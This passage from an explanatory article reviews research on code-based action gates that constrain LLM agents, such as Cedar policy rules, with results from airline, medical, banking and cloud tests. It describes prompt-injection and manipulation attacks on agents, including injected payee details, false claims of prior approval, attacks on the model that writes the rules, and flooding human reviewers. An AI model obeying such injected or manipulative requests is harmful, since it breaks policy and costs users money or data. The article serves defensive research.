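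Yu and colleagues used the same airline tasks but had gemma-4-26B, the language model that also served as the agent, write the rules from the policy. The share of the agent's changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, as judged by a separate set of hand-written rules. Part of the reason is that the agent made far fewer changes. The gate refused 226 attempts, and completed changes fell from 353 to 116. The agent's chance of solving a task in all three attempts still rose from 23% to 37%.

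Neither airline experiment included an adaptive attacker. Some simulated customers pushed for forbidden changes, but none of them studied the gates and designed requests to get around them.

### Which rules can ordinary code check?

Gates are only useful for requirements that somebody can write as code. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks of agent safety and security and found requirements precise enough to verify in only seven. Most of the others relied on the agent's common sense or gave it a broad goal, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word.

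They then went through three policies line by line, for an airline agent, a voice assistant in a car and an assistant for medical records. Of 126 requirements, they judged that code could enforce 93, or 74%:

| Policy | Requirements that code can enforce |
|---|---|
| Airline | 42 of 51 |
| Car assistant | 17 of 18 |
| Medical records | 34 of 57 |

All but five of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. The other five needed the gate to track the order of actions or where information came from.

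The requirements that code couldn't enforce were mostly about how the agent talks and reasons, such as keeping a neutral tone, not making things up, asking questions in a certain order, or using common sense. For example, the airline policy prohibits the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Code could block compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", and it would apply that rule exactly. But it would block compensation for a customer who wrote "I want my money back for the hotel" and allow it for one who wrote "I don't need compensation".

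The 74% figure is probably too high for agents in general, because two of the policies came from the few benchmarks with precise rules. Language models wrote the medical policy, partly in response to a request for rules that could be verified.

Hong and colleagues also measured how often agents broke the enforceable rules when the rules appeared only in their instructions. On the airline tasks, GPT-4o broke at least one rule in 52% of runs and GPT-5 in 20%. On 50 medical tasks in which a simulated user tried to manipulate the agent, GPT-5 did so in 62%. Gates reduced all these figures to zero, but that was guaranteed because the researchers counted violations with the same checks that the gates enforced. It is more informative that the agents didn't complete fewer tasks with gates. GPT-5's success rate rose from 59% to 72% on the in-car tasks and from 59% to 67% on the ordinary medical tasks,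 and hardly changed on the airline tasks. A language model had written the manipulative tasks in advance, so these attackers weren't adaptive either.

### Turning a written policy into code

Writing gates by hand is slow, and companies usually keep their policies as ordinary documents. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* describes software that translates such documents into Cedar, a language for access rules that Amazon released as open source. A Cedar rule permits or forbids an action under stated conditions. The payment limit could look like this:

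`forbid (principal, action == Action::"Pay", resource) when { context.amount > 500 };`

Cedar allows an action only if a "permit" rule covers it and no "forbid" rule does. An engineer can read these rules, and software can check whether two of them conflict.

Gemini 3 Pro translates a written policy into draft Cedar rules. Cedar's software then checks the draft for errors such as bad syntax, references to tools that don't exist and rules that can never apply. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether the rules mean the same as the original text, and Gemini 3 Pro revises them. The finished gate runs without a language model, but whether it enforces the intended policy still depends partly on a model's judgement.

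The researchers translated the medical policy used by Hong and colleagues, added some rules from that team's code, and replayed recordings of agents at work. The Cedar rules blocked between 94% and 100% of the recordings in which the agent tried to change a medical record, depending on the test. They took this as a sign that their rules covered more of the policy than the 23 rules Hong and colleagues had written by hand.

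But the rules also blocked nearly all changes on ordinary tasks, where nobody was misusing the agent. A gate that refused every change would have scored just as well. Some of these refusals may have been correct, since two of the rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before writing anything. A live agent might have read the error message, done both and continued. A recording can't show whether it would have, and the researchers didn't measure how many tasks agents could still complete.

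Cedar also keeps no memory between decisions. It can enforce the payment firm's daily cap only if other software tracks the running total and supplies it with each request, so an auditor has to check that software too.

Yu and colleagues measured how often translating a policy into rules produces errors. Of the rules that gemma-4-26B drafted, 37% were defective for the airline and 13% for an online shop. The shop's policy required the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the ones for looking customers up, until the agent had identified the customer, so no conversation could have got past that point. In a separate test without automatic checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules could never have worked.

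A simple program caught these defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools. It couldn't catch a rule that ran but misstated the policy. For example, one phone company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before asking for payment, but the model produced a rule that forbade asking for payment while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying recorded conversations through the gate. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. Because the gate is deterministic, they needed to replay each conversation only once.

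### What gates cost

Even a correct translation can miss rules that matter. In the online shop, Yu and colleagues' gate let through 40 changes that broke the policy. More than half broke one of two clauses for which the software had produced no rule, such as the one on where a refund may go. Because the gate had no rule to enforce, nobody would have seen a denial or an error in normal use.

Gates can also stop agents from doing their jobs. On AgentDojo, Yu and colleagues mostly relied on one idea, that the agent may act only on people, accounts or addresses that the user has named. The results with gemma-4-26B varied widely between types of work:

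| Type of work | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the gate | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel booking | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Email, files and calendar | 7.3% → 0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Team messaging | 70.5% → 0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

In banking and travel booking, the loss of completed tasks was small enough to be due to chance. In team messaging, the gate made the agent almost useless, because much of its work involved names and links it found in messages. An attacker also relies on the agent acting on what it reads, and the rule can't distinguish the two cases. Most of the attacks that got through in travel booking only asked the agent to recommend a particular hotel in its answer, so there was no action for the gate to check.

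The payment agent has the same difficulty, since its job is to act on invoices. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the account number appeared only in that bill. The gate blocked the payment, which stopped the attack but also left the bill unpaid. The firm's approved list avoids this problem for regular suppliers, but a person must check each new one.

### Have attackers tried to beat the gates?

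There is little evidence from adaptive attackers. Yu and colleagues wrote an attack that used false claims about the facts their gate checks, such as a claim that the account holder had already approved the payment. It failed in all 144 tests, although in 7 of them the agent paid someone the user had paid before. The same researchers designed both the gate and the attack, so an outside attacker might do better.

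Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a gate whose rules a language model writes and updates for each task. With an agent that used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, Progent cut the average success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to mislead the model that writes the rules was no more successful, at 2.6%. The researchers warn that this attack may have been weak, because its milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey it. Progent also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed while under attack, from 45% to 27%.

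In that attack, the attacker tried to get the rules changed. Narisetty and colleagues did not test an attack that uses only permitted actions, but they name it as the next experiment. It is the most important experiment for a firm with fixed rules, because attackers who can't get a forbidden action through will look for ways to cause harm with permitted ones.

### Combining gates with learned filters

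A firm can use a gate to limit the damage and a learned filter to catch fraud within the limit. The order of authority matters. Wahi, whose system lets language models revise another model's instructions, follows the rule that a mechanical rejection overrides a model's approval and never the reverse. For payments, this means

run the payment only if the gate allows it and the filter allows it.

With this arrangement, an attacker who completely defeats the filter still can't exceed the gate's limits. If the filter could overrule the gate, an attacker who fooled the filter could get a forbidden payment through, and the theorem would no longer apply. The firm has to accept more false alarms in return.

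Each layer does a different job:

| Layer | What the firm relies on it for | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Action gate | Keeping every payment within the limits | Fraud that stays within the limits |
| Learned filter | Catching most forged invoices, including small ones | Forgeries that an attacker has found by searching |
| Human reviewer | Questions such as whether the firm ever ordered the goods | Convincing forgeries, especially when the reviewer is tired |

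He and Yu tested a layered design for agents that manage cloud computers. Fixed rules blocked 2,325 of 2,500 unsafe proposals. A further check, which compared the agent's stated reason with the real state of the system, blocked the other 175. For example, it would reject a request to shut down machines because of overheating if their temperatures were normal. All the requests were simulated, and the attacks weren't adaptive. An attacker who waited until a machine really was hot might have passed both checks.

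Human review also needs a gate behind it. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) simulated a persistent attacker who wears down defences. Under its assumptions, every combination of defences based on prompts and detectors eventually failed, while a strict gate stopped all severe actions. Sending an action to a person whenever untrusted text had influenced it cut the remaining harm by 62%. But without a gate, human review failed when the attacker flooded reviewers with requests, unless a fixed rule limited how many they could approve.
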